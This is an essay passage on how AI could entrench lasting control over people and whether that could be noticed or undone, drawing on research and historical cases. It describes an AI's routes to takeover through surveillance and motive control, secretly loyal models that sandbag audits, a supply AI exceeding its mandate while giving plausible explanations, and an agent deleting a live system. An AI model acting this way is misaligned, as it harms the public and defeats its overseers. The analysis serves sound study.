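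- **Optimism.** Surveys from 1990 led the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp to conclude that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of success. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann had praised the survey-based account that he was defending but found problems with its theory and data.

Opp's finding is compatible with Kuran's. The first people to protest may have been unusually hopeful, while most of their neighbours thought the government was safe. Memory could also have distorted the protesters' answers, since they were asked only after they had won. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, newly opened archives have clarified what leaders did in 1989 but revealed little about why crowds formed.

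Kuran's theory is difficult to test in advance because it predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people. A quiet country might be full of secret opponents or contented citizens. The theory explains why rule by fear can end so abruptly, whatever the exact causes were in 1989. But it assumes that what people privately want stays fixed, so it explains less about rulers who change what people want.

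Kuran argued that when people hide their views, they distort public discussion, which changes what others come to want. Long obedience could therefore turn control of actions into control of motives, and people who had lived under communism did keep some of its values after it fell. Kuran also noticed that revolutionary governments usually indoctrinate and repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution. He thought they do this because the new leaders remember how fast the old regime's support vanished.

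### What an AI could do that dictators could not

An AI could remove some of the weaknesses that brought down human rulers. In the town example, machines that could arrest 200 people at once would keep the chance of arrest at 20% even if all 1,000 residents disobeyed, so a crowd could no longer protect its members by growing. The AI might also read enough private messages to notice who was becoming braver, and act against the second protester before the third heard about the protest. Guriev describes Xi Jinping as already using information technology to target terror more precisely.

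This would depend on what people could keep secret. Bostrom mentions that reliable lie detection could help a singleton to form, and that cryptography could make one harder to form, at least if it relied on strong central control. People who could exchange messages the AI could not read might still find out how many others agreed with them.

Bostrom claims that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies become good enough to prevent any internal challenge. In terms of the obedience model, surveillance keeps the chance of arrest high, and mind control keeps the gain from disobeying low. Using both would guard against sudden revolt and slow decay.

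A singleton would also escape the outside pressures that limit bad governments today. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may lose ground to competitors, and other states may invade it. Its people may emigrate, or see that life is better elsewhere and demand reform. East Germans could watch West German television and, by the summer of 1989, escape through Hungary, but people under a singleton would have no other country to watch or flee to.

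### The argument of *AGI and Lock-In*

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, give a more detailed argument that control could last for an extremely long time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do at least the intellectual work people can do. "Lock-in" means that some feature of the world becomes fixed for a very long time. The argument has five main premises:

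1. **A computer can store complex goals.** If an AI's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, this may need only one file. If they are not, the institution can store the whole AI.
2. **The stored goals need not decay.** Computers can compare copies, find errors and repair them. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against local disasters.
3. **AI systems can apply the goals to new cases.** When they disagree about what the goals imply, they can restart an unaltered copy of the original AI and ask it.
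4. **AI systems can do the enforcing.** An institution staffed by machines would not have to hand power to a new generation, and its police would have no private reasons to defect.
5. **Nobody else is strong enough to stop it.** The institution has enough economic and military power to defeat any opponent.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They describe what would be technically feasible if most of the world's powers agreed to set up the institution, without predicting that anyone will.

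The second premise is the most secure. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With 15 copies, it is less than one in a trillion. Human institutions have nothing comparable. Students and successors pass on a founder's ideas, each may change them a little, and nobody can restore the founder to ask what he meant.

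Error correction protects against accidents but not against an intelligent opponent. Someone with authority over the checking program could set it to treat the wrong version as correct, and it would then spread that version everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues accept that worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could still end an otherwise very stable institution.

Lasting for millions of years would also require a very low rate of failure. An institution with a 1% chance of collapse each century would have an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, it would need a risk of about one in 14,000 per century.

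Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of that case, described his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* defends the idea much more fully, but it still concerns machines that nobody has built.

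### Four ways it could fail

**Drift among copies.** An AI can be stored unchanged, but it has to learn while it works. Two copies that spend a century on different planets or in different ministries may come to interpret the same goal differently. The institution could restart every copy from the original once a year, but each would lose what it had learned. It could give them notes on the past year, though the notes might also change how they behaved. The more the world changes, the more the copies have to learn, and the harder it is to tell learning from drift.

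A perfectly preserved rule can still change in meaning when people apply it to situations its writers didn't foresee. The US Constitution has banned unreasonable searches since 1791. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search, and in 1967 it decided that listening in on a call was one. Similarly, an AI with the goal of protecting human beings might have to decide whether an uploaded mind counts as one. Asking the original AI helps only if it has a definite answer. If its answer depends on the wording of the question, whoever words it has some power over the outcome.

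**Outside rivals.** The fifth premise assumes that the institution has already won. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. That outcome would make the premise easier to satisfy. Without such a concentration, several powers might each lock in different goals and then compete. Space colonies could also become rivals. A colony 100 light years away would wait 200 years for a reply, so it would have to govern itself, and the institution would have to trust that its copies there had not drifted from its goals.

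The institution could split into factions. Its founders may disagree about its goals or try to change them later. Its AI systems could also divide. For example, the system that runs the factories might compete for energy with the one that runs the army. Shared goals make a split less likely, but each system would have different evidence about which need was more urgent. If the army's system concluded that the factories were endangering the shared goal, it might seize them to protect that goal.

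The first premise is currently the least secure, because researchers cannot yet reliably give an AI a chosen goal or check that it has that goal. If that remains true, error correction might perfectly preserve the wrong goal. That would be bad for whoever had tried to choose the goal, but the resulting institution would be no less stable.

### Does absorption last longer?

The obedience model no longer applies to an absorbed agent, so the AI does not have to police it. If the AI also decides which new agents are created, none will arrive with the old wants. Absorption therefore avoids both ways the AI could lose control of the town.

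Its stability depends instead on whether the enlarged AI remains one agent. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of developing different goals. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 63%:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

One rebel copy among 1,000 would usually be easy to find and reset, because the other 999 would detect that it disagreed with them. A flaw shared by all the copies would be more dangerous. If they all drifted in the same direction, only a comparison with the stored original would show the change. A hacker who found a weakness in one copy could also use it against the rest.

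If two AI systems merged their goals but kept a separate department for each original set, their old dispute could return as a dispute over budgets. They would be more likely to stay united if a single system pursued the combined goal and neither side could take its share back. But then the weaker side couldn't correct a bad bargain.

Absorption could plausibly last longest if an AI absorbed everyone able to resist it and kept its own copies in agreement. This is an inference, since no ruler has ever absorbed a population. Partial absorption would be much less secure. If an AI replaced all the staff of a ministry, officials could no longer block its decisions, but citizens would want the same things as before. The AI would still have to frighten them, deceive them or change their minds.

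## Which kind of control can be undone

Control that would last for centuries if nobody interfered might still be easy for someone to end. Calling it "reversible" could mean three different things:

1. Someone could remove the AI from its position.
2. Those who could remove it would still want to.
3. People could get back what they had lost.

A town that drives out an invader has achieved the first two, but it can never recover any archives the invader burned.

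| | Control of actions | Control of motives | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone remove the AI? | Only if enough people survive with weapons, skills or something the AI needs | Often easily, since the AI may have no other defence | Only agents it has not absorbed |
| Would they want to? | Usually | Often not | Outsiders might, but the absorbed agents no longer want anything |
| Could they restore what was lost? | Property and offices, but not lives | Perhaps, but people may not want their old wants back | Only from copies, records or surviving members |

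### Property, wants and missing agents

Land, factories and computers still exist after someone seizes them. When Germany reunified in 1990, the law let people reclaim property that the East German state had confiscated, or receive compensation if they could not reclaim it. It excluded land taken under Soviet occupation between 1945 and 1949, so even with the old regime gone, getting property back depended on a political decision. Regaining control can also depend on skill. If an AI had run a country's power grid for 40 years, people might regain the grid and find that nobody knew how to operate it.

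Changing what people want creates the opposite problem. In the council example, the councillors who are attached to the system could switch it off that afternoon, but they don't want to. Outsiders, such as a neighbouring country that never used the system, might do it for them, but they would be overruling people who were content.

Unlike a dead person, an AI system that another AI has overwritten could be restored if somebody had kept a copy where the other AI could not reach it. But the restored system would lack anything it had learned after the copy was made, and its computers and customers might be gone. A merger is harder to undo because the two original systems may not be separable within the new one.

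Institutions can return after being absorbed if their members survive. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and for 123 years there was no independent Polish state. It returned in 1918 because millions of people still spoke Polish and wanted a country of their own. Similarly, if an AI replaced every official in a ministry, the change could be undone as long as citizens remembered what the ministry was for and wanted people to run it again.

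Chin and colleagues list several ways to lose the ability to set goals, and three match these cases. An agent may cease to exist, like the overwritten AI. The members of a group may be unable to come together to choose a goal, like the Poles before 1918. Or an agent may be unable to change its goals, which is the danger for people whose motives an AI controls.

### Whose standard?

Suppose outsiders switch off an AI adviser that a whole population has come to love. This is a rescue by the standards people had before they met the adviser, but a serious loss by the standards they have now. Nobody can call the reversal an improvement without first deciding which standards count.

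In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available, through a process that people neither choose nor notice. In the fable behind the title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately trying to want less, as a Stoic might. He argued that if people are satisfied only because they have stopped wanting what they can't have, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the arrangement is just.

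Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A man who prefers the country might move to the city and come to prefer it. If he has learned something about city life, he should still prefer the city after moving back. If he returns to preferring the country, he had only adapted to his circumstances. A similar test might work for people living under an AI. Suppose people in a few districts regained control of their own services for five years and came to like having it. If they still wanted that control after the AI took over again, they would have learned something about governing themselves. If they stopped wanting it, they would only have adapted to having it.

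This test is less useful against an AI that directly changes what people want, because the AI could leave every option open and people would still choose the ones that served its goals. Elster himself doubted that rulers could usually produce resignation on purpose, even when they benefited from it, but an AI that talked to each person every day might be better at it.

#### Judging a want by its history

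One way to decide which wants count is to ask how people acquired them. The philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a want is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way it developed, had they been paying attention and able to think clearly. If a chatbot flattered a man into wanting to depend on it, that want would probably fail this test.

But a want can be worth keeping even if it was acquired in a bad way. A woman whose parents frightened her into telling the truth may condemn what they did and still be glad that she is honest. Removing her honesty would not help her. Everyone also gets their first values from other people, long before they can judge how those people are teaching them.

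#### Judging a want by reflection

Harry Frankfurt's view avoids this difficulty. He thinks what matters is whether a person identifies with a want on reflection, however they came by it, so the honest woman can keep her honesty.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele shows what this view misses. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has a more relaxed life and likes it. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's values. On reflection, Beth approves of her new values as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers. A test based only on reflection can't distinguish the two women, even though the brainwashers replaced Beth's values without asking her.

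This second objection is more serious when the controller is an AI, since a thorough AI would also shape people's reflection. But the history test doesn't justify restoring Beth's old values by the same method. That would manipulate her a second time, and by then she might have friendships and projects that depend on her new values.

A more modest reversal would be to tell people what the AI did, give them time away from it and offer them a real alternative, then let them decide whether to go back. This would not require anyone to determine which of these people's wants were the true ones. Some people might return to the AI, and nearly all might if its influence were deep enough.

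Another reason to try suspending an AI does not depend on whose standards are right. People who regret suspending it can switch it back on if they kept a copy, but they may have no way to remove it if they leave it in charge and later regret that. This favours suspending an AI over deleting it, at least if people can manage without it in the meantime. The argument is much weaker if suspending it would stop hospitals from working.

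### Wants that outlived their regimes

Germany provides unusually good evidence on what happens to people's wants after the government that encouraged them is gone. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated the country's division as an experiment. East and West Germans had been similar before 1945, then lived under different systems until 1990. In later surveys, both groups said whether the state or private individuals and organisations should provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old.

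East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the researchers accounted for their economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. According to NBER's summary of the research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, about a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and so gained more from redistribution. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln estimated that the two groups' views would converge in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years.

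For most of the questions, that now looks optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to give the main responsibility to the state. The gap narrowed by between 3.6 and 6.5 points in the next five years, and then the change slowed down. On support for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points in 2017, only 1.5 points less than 15 years earlier. At that rate it would take almost another century to close:

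9.8 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 15) = 98 years

Most of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones, because individuals had largely stopped changing their minds. Even some Germans born after reunification seem to have picked up these views from parents who had lived in the East, though the evidence was clear on only two of the five questions. In the model of the town ruled by an AI, newcomers arrive with the old wants. If parents pass on the new wants instead, control of motives would decay more slowly than it does in the model.

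The comparison is imperfect because some differences between East and West may be older than the division, and many people who disliked communism left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Wanting state pensions is also very different from wanting the Communist Party back. The regime's influence on what people wanted lasted for decades after it fell, but gave it no way to return.

The second German case comes from *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015), which used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. The paper counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. One question was whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution.

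About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, who were between six and 15 when the war ended. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that being born in that decade added 5.8 percentage points to the 3.6% rate among everyone else. They think schools were probably more effective than radio or cinema. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so Nazi indoctrination worked best where it could build on existing prejudice.

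Among people born in the 1920s, women but not men were also more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. The study compares generations, so it cannot fully separate the effect of Nazi schooling from that of a wartime childhood. It also shows that most indoctrination fails or fades, since about nine in ten of the children of the 1930s did not hold such extreme views 50 or 60 years later. But some of the hatred persisted even though the Allies had removed the regime, banned its party and changed the schools.

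These two cases also help with the question of standards. Nearly everyone would call it an improvement if an old man lost his hatred of Jews, even if he endorsed it on reflection, because the hatred threatens other people. That argument does not apply to someone who wants the state to look after the unemployed. There is also no fixed point to return that person's views to, because West Germans also came to favour a larger role for the state between 1997 and 2017.

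### When an open door is not enough

Removing a barrier may do little if people aren't interested in what is behind it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with 1,800 university students in Beijing (about 1,400 according to summaries of the published version). They gave randomly chosen students free tools for bypassing China's internet censorship for 18 months. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit Western news sites, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small cash rewards.

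Access to tools for bypassing censorship had little effect on its own. Nearly half the students never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that less than 5% used them to read foreign news.

The encouragement worked much better. Students who received it spent 435% more time on foreign news sites even after the rewards stopped. They became more sceptical of the government and more likely to want changes in the country's institutions. When the experiment ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had avoided foreign news because they underestimated its value to them, not because they were afraid.

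In Elster's terms, this looks more like learning than adaptation, because the new interest outlasted the rewards. It also offers some hope of undoing an AI's control of motives, since four months of mild encouragement created a lasting desire. But someone outside the system had to provide that encouragement. A dominant AI would have good reason to prevent this, and people who had never wanted independent news would not complain.

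The news also did not spread far by itself. If a student read foreign sites and knew about a censored event, each roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. With five roommates, that would add up to about 0.6 extra people:

5 × 0.127 ≈ 0.6

News tends to die out when each informed person informs, on average, fewer than one other. Students also talk to people outside their rooms, so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, Chen and Yang calculated that the censorship could survive if many more students got access without encouragement. If all students got access and encouragement, enough of them would start reading foreign news to inform the rest.

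### Talking people out of a false belief

False beliefs may be easier to undo than wants. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to talk them out of it, and others talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

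Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers contacted people again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller when the theory was central to someone's worldview, and larger among people who trusted AI and public institutions.

In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the study. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan attributes the concern to inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The number of participants fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the data still showed a lasting 20% reduction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent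 experiments.

It is unclear why this effect lasted when most of the change in political opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months. It may have lasted because a specific fact can refute a specific claim, and people remember that the claim is wrong. Someone who becomes a little more supportive of nuclear power has no such refutation to remember, and they keep finding reasons in the news to change their mind again.

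AI can also create such beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, and people who talked to them trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against the theory. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

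Deception is therefore fairly reversible if someone corrects the lie and people are willing to listen. An AI that wanted its lies to last could try to prevent this by controlling the channels people use and making them distrust everyone else. Because the size of the original effect depended on trust, making people distrust other sources might work even where those sources remained available.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

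The closest real case of people defending an AI system from its own developer involves GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users liked for its warm and agreeable manner. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from normal use. Users organised on X under the hashtag #Keep4o and, according to VentureBeat, argued that the model's tone and emotional responsiveness made it uniquely valuable for everyday tasks and personal support.

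OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week the model went offline. Free Press Journal reports that over 33% of them described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion. These figures come from people who cared enough to post, so they are weak evidence about the average user.

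On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure may also understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users.

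The reaction was again intense. PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for street protests in San Francisco, at OpenAI's headquarters, and in other cities. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) quoted supporters who called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and objected to the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

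This time OpenAI went ahead. It did not withdraw the model completely, since OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. (Free Press Journal reported that this access would end too.)

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o at any time because it controlled the servers. But in August it was unwilling to do so against the wishes of paying customers, whose attachment to the model delayed its withdrawal by about six months. A government that wanted to retire a popular AI system would face voters instead of customers, and a small group of voters might stop it if they cared about no other issue and everyone else was indifferent.

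The delay may also have made the withdrawal easier. OpenAI used the time to improve its newer models, and according to Techzine it considered them good enough by January to make the change workable. Offering people a substitute and time to get used to it might therefore weaken an attachment that an abrupt shutdown would strengthen. Or it may only transfer the attachment to the next model, and the company would keep its influence over its users.

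Nobody has shown that GPT-4o wanted to stay in service or tried to make people defend it. Its manner came from its training, and users became attached to the model. Many also had practical reasons to object, such as creative projects or accessibility tools they had built around it. GPT-4o ran no essential systems, such as power stations, that would fail without it.

The case is good evidence that attachment can delay a shutdown, but much weaker evidence that it could prevent one. OpenAI's managers could decide to shut down GPT-4o without sharing their users' attachment to it. They might have found the decision much harder if they had been talking to it every night.

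## Which kind of control can be noticed

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the company's managers knew which system they were removing and how many people used it. But people under an AI's control might not know there was anything to remove. How much they could notice depends on how the AI controls them. No study has compared the routes by how noticeable they are, so the table is an inference.

| Route | What it leaves behind | Who is best placed to notice |
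|---|---|---|
| Threats | Demands and punishments | The people under threat |
| Control of resources | Computer use, payments, electricity use and deliveries of equipment | Cloud companies, banks, power companies and suppliers |
| Control of motives | A gradual change in what many people want | Researchers who can compare them with people the AI has not influenced |
| Absorption | Unusual decisions in rare cases | Anyone who kept a copy or a record of the original system |

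A threat works only if its target knows about it. Outsiders may still miss the threat, since frightened people often pretend to be content, as many did in communist Eastern Europe before 1989.

### Traces of computers and money

An AI that gathers resources needs computers, electricity and money, and the companies that supply them keep records. *Signals in the Noise*, which five researchers published in June 2026, examines how much of this outsiders could see through open-source intelligence, meaning the collection and analysis of publicly available information. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 kinds of trace, including these six:

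| Trace | Can outsiders monitor it? | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, in which an AI disobeys or manipulates them | Yes | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Yes | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run leading models | Partly | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other computers | Hardly, unless regulators give them access | High |
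| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | Yes | Medium |
| Activity at a speed or for a length of time no human could manage | Partly | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

Network traffic is useful for detection because few companies have enough hardware to run the most advanced models. An agent that relies on such a model has to send each step of its reasoning to one of these companies. One interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

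But ordinary software sends the same kind of traffic, and a busy agent can be cheap to run. The researchers estimate that one might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of text) a day for about $75.

False alarms are therefore a serious problem. Suppose a cloud company hosts a million agents, ten of which are out of control. Its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

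- Correct alarms: 9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. A security engineer told the researchers about years of attempts to automatically flag odd behaviour on servers: "we never really succeeded at that". Looking for the known habits of particular attackers had worked better, but nobody has much experience with how rogue AI systems behave.

How much outsiders can see also depends on where an agent runs. If it runs in a company's cloud account, they will see almost nothing unless someone exposes a log by mistake. If it runs on a local machine but uses a model in the cloud, they may see its connections to the model's provider. If the agent and the model both run on the operator's own hardware, outsiders will see almost nothing. Several interviewees were not very worried about agents on home computers, because models small enough to run on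 them could not reason well. An AI with its own data centre would not have that weakness, but analysts can follow the construction of large data centres in commercial satellite images.

The best existing example of open-source detection is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It analysed more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. In one, an AI model kept up a deception for months. The monthly number of incidents grew almost fivefold, though some of that growth could come from people using more agents or becoming keener to report incidents. None of the incidents shows an AI running independently in the outside world.

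The researchers conclude that open-source methods cannot, by themselves, detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the most revealing evidence, such as internal logs, is private. The agents' messages in the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later were also private.

### When an AI breaks no rules

Traces help only if someone sees them as a sign of trouble. Suppose an AI runs an investment company. It buys a data centre, then a power station to supply it, and then a company that makes drones. It pays its taxes and publishes its accounts. Journalists could list everything it owned, but the list would look much like any ambitious company's and would not show what the AI planned to do with the drones.

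*Signals in the Noise* describes a similar case inside a government. A defence ministry lets an AI system manage military supplies, with access to budgets, purchasing and transport. The system pursues efficiency so aggressively that it starts making decisions its commanders did not intend. When officials ask about these decisions, it gives reasonable-sounding explanations. After six months, the armed forces depend on it so much that overriding it would disrupt their operations. They discover the problem only during a conflict, when troops at the front run short of supplies.

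The ministry's security staff would have found no break-in, because they had authorised all the system's access. The researchers consider this kind of case more urgent because it requires no new abilities, and they think it is harder to detect from outside. Analysts could look for contracts that keep widening the system's role, or for purchases that go to fewer and fewer suppliers. But both can have innocent explanations, and someone has to judge whether the system is still doing what the ministry wants.

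Operators may also miss an agent's growing control because they tend to check its work less carefully as it proves useful, and lose track of what it has done. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services gave an AI coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. People noticed that mistake because the service stopped. If an agent gradually took over more of a company's decisions without breaking anything, there would be no outage to alert them.

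One way around the difficulty is to set limits in advance. If a law barred any AI-run company from owning more than a certain share of the country's computing power, regulators would only have to measure each company's share, not work out the AI's intentions. But such a limit would miss an AI that spread its purchases among companies with no visible connection to one another.

### Do people notice an AI's influence?

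People who change their minds while using an AI often do not realise that it influenced them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side.

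People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media was good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written alone. People with an assistant did more than accept its text to finish quickly. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant still affected posts that took four to six minutes to write.

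Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced when it supported their opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted them. Even when it contradicted them, only about 20% believed it had influenced their argument.

These figures suggest that the more people an AI persuades, the fewer will notice its bias. Suppose a population is evenly divided on an issue. About 20% would notice a biased assistant, halfway between 10% and 30%. If the assistant then persuaded enough people that 90% agreed with it, only about 12% would notice:

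0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

This assumes that people who have changed their minds then notice as little as those who agreed from the start, which the experiment did not test.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most did not realise that its suggestions were biased. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change. Noticing an AI's influence may therefore not be enough to resist it.

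Part of the explanation may be that people feel in charge while they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an AI shift from remembering their own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. They can reject any suggestion, but the AI has still influenced what they think about.

Flattery can also make an AI seem fair. The Transmitter describes a study in which 11 leading models agreed with users nearly 50% more often than other people did. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "honest", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views.

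These studies measured opinions soon after a short task, so they do not show that an AI could change people's deeper wants without their noticing. A large change might be easier to spot than a small one. Friends and relatives might also notice when someone starts to organise their life around an AI, unless they are doing the same.

### Labels that people believe and ignore

If people do not notice an AI's influence, a label could at least tell them that an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest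 nothing about who wrote it.

Of the people who received a label, 92% believed it. The messages changed opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by only 0.11 points. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 2 points in either direction, which is far too small to cancel the effect of the message.

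The 2024 experiment used policies that few people feel strongly about. Labels have worked better in some other settings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that they made people less likely to believe what an AI-generated image implied, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports research in which the label "AI-written" made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect.

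Images may differ from arguments because a photograph is evidence of an event only if somebody really took it, while an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. Labels would be even less effective against emotional attachment, since someone who talks to an AI companion every night already knows it is an AI.

### The missing comparison group

Researchers can detect influence that no individual notices, but only if some people have not been exposed to it. Suppose an AI system shifts its users' opinions by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the shift, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no shift. The number of people they need in each group is:

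n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,089

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Researchers would therefore need about 1,100 users of the system and 1,100 people who had never used it, which an ordinary polling company could easily survey.

They would need even fewer people if they had measured opinions before the system arrived. Gallegos and colleagues planned for only 500 people per label to detect a 3-point difference, because they could compare each person's answers before and after reading the message, which removes much of the variation between people.

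Detecting the shift becomes harder as the system spreads. If people in the comparison group have picked up half the shift from friends who use the system, the difference between the groups falls to 1.5 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people researchers need, to about 4,400 in each group. Once everyone uses the system, the groups no longer differ, and no number of participants would be enough.

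Pollsters could see that opinions had changed over the years, but they would not know whether the AI or something else, such as a war or a recession, had caused the change. Researchers were able to measure the effect of China's new textbooks only because provinces introduced them in different years. A government could measure the effect of an AI adviser in a similar way by giving the adviser to some districts first, but it would have to decide to do so before everyone had access.

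### Secret loyalties

An AI can have hidden motives too. Davidson and colleagues use the term "secret loyalty" for an AI that appears to serve one institution but works for someone else. They worry most about the head of an AI company who has replaced the staff with obedient AI systems. The head could order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The army might eventually buy one of these systems and would test it carefully, but by then the whole line might be working to pass such tests.

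Auditors could fail if their own AI tools are much weaker than the company's, or if the company doesn't let them examine the model's internal workings and training data. Davidson and colleagues also say that a secretly loyal AI could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities.

In 2025, deceptive training was thought to be still basic and easy to discover, and it was thought very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major system without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about the future. Some think people will be able to give more capable systems hidden objectives that are hard to detect, and others believe security measures will prevent this.

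Auditors have some advantages over someone trying to tell whether a person's wants have changed. They can question an AI thousands of times, reset it between conversations and sometimes examine its internals. Anthropic tested how much these advantages help in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in AI training would score highly, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

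*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and tested it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. After each investigation, the investigator could make ten guesses.

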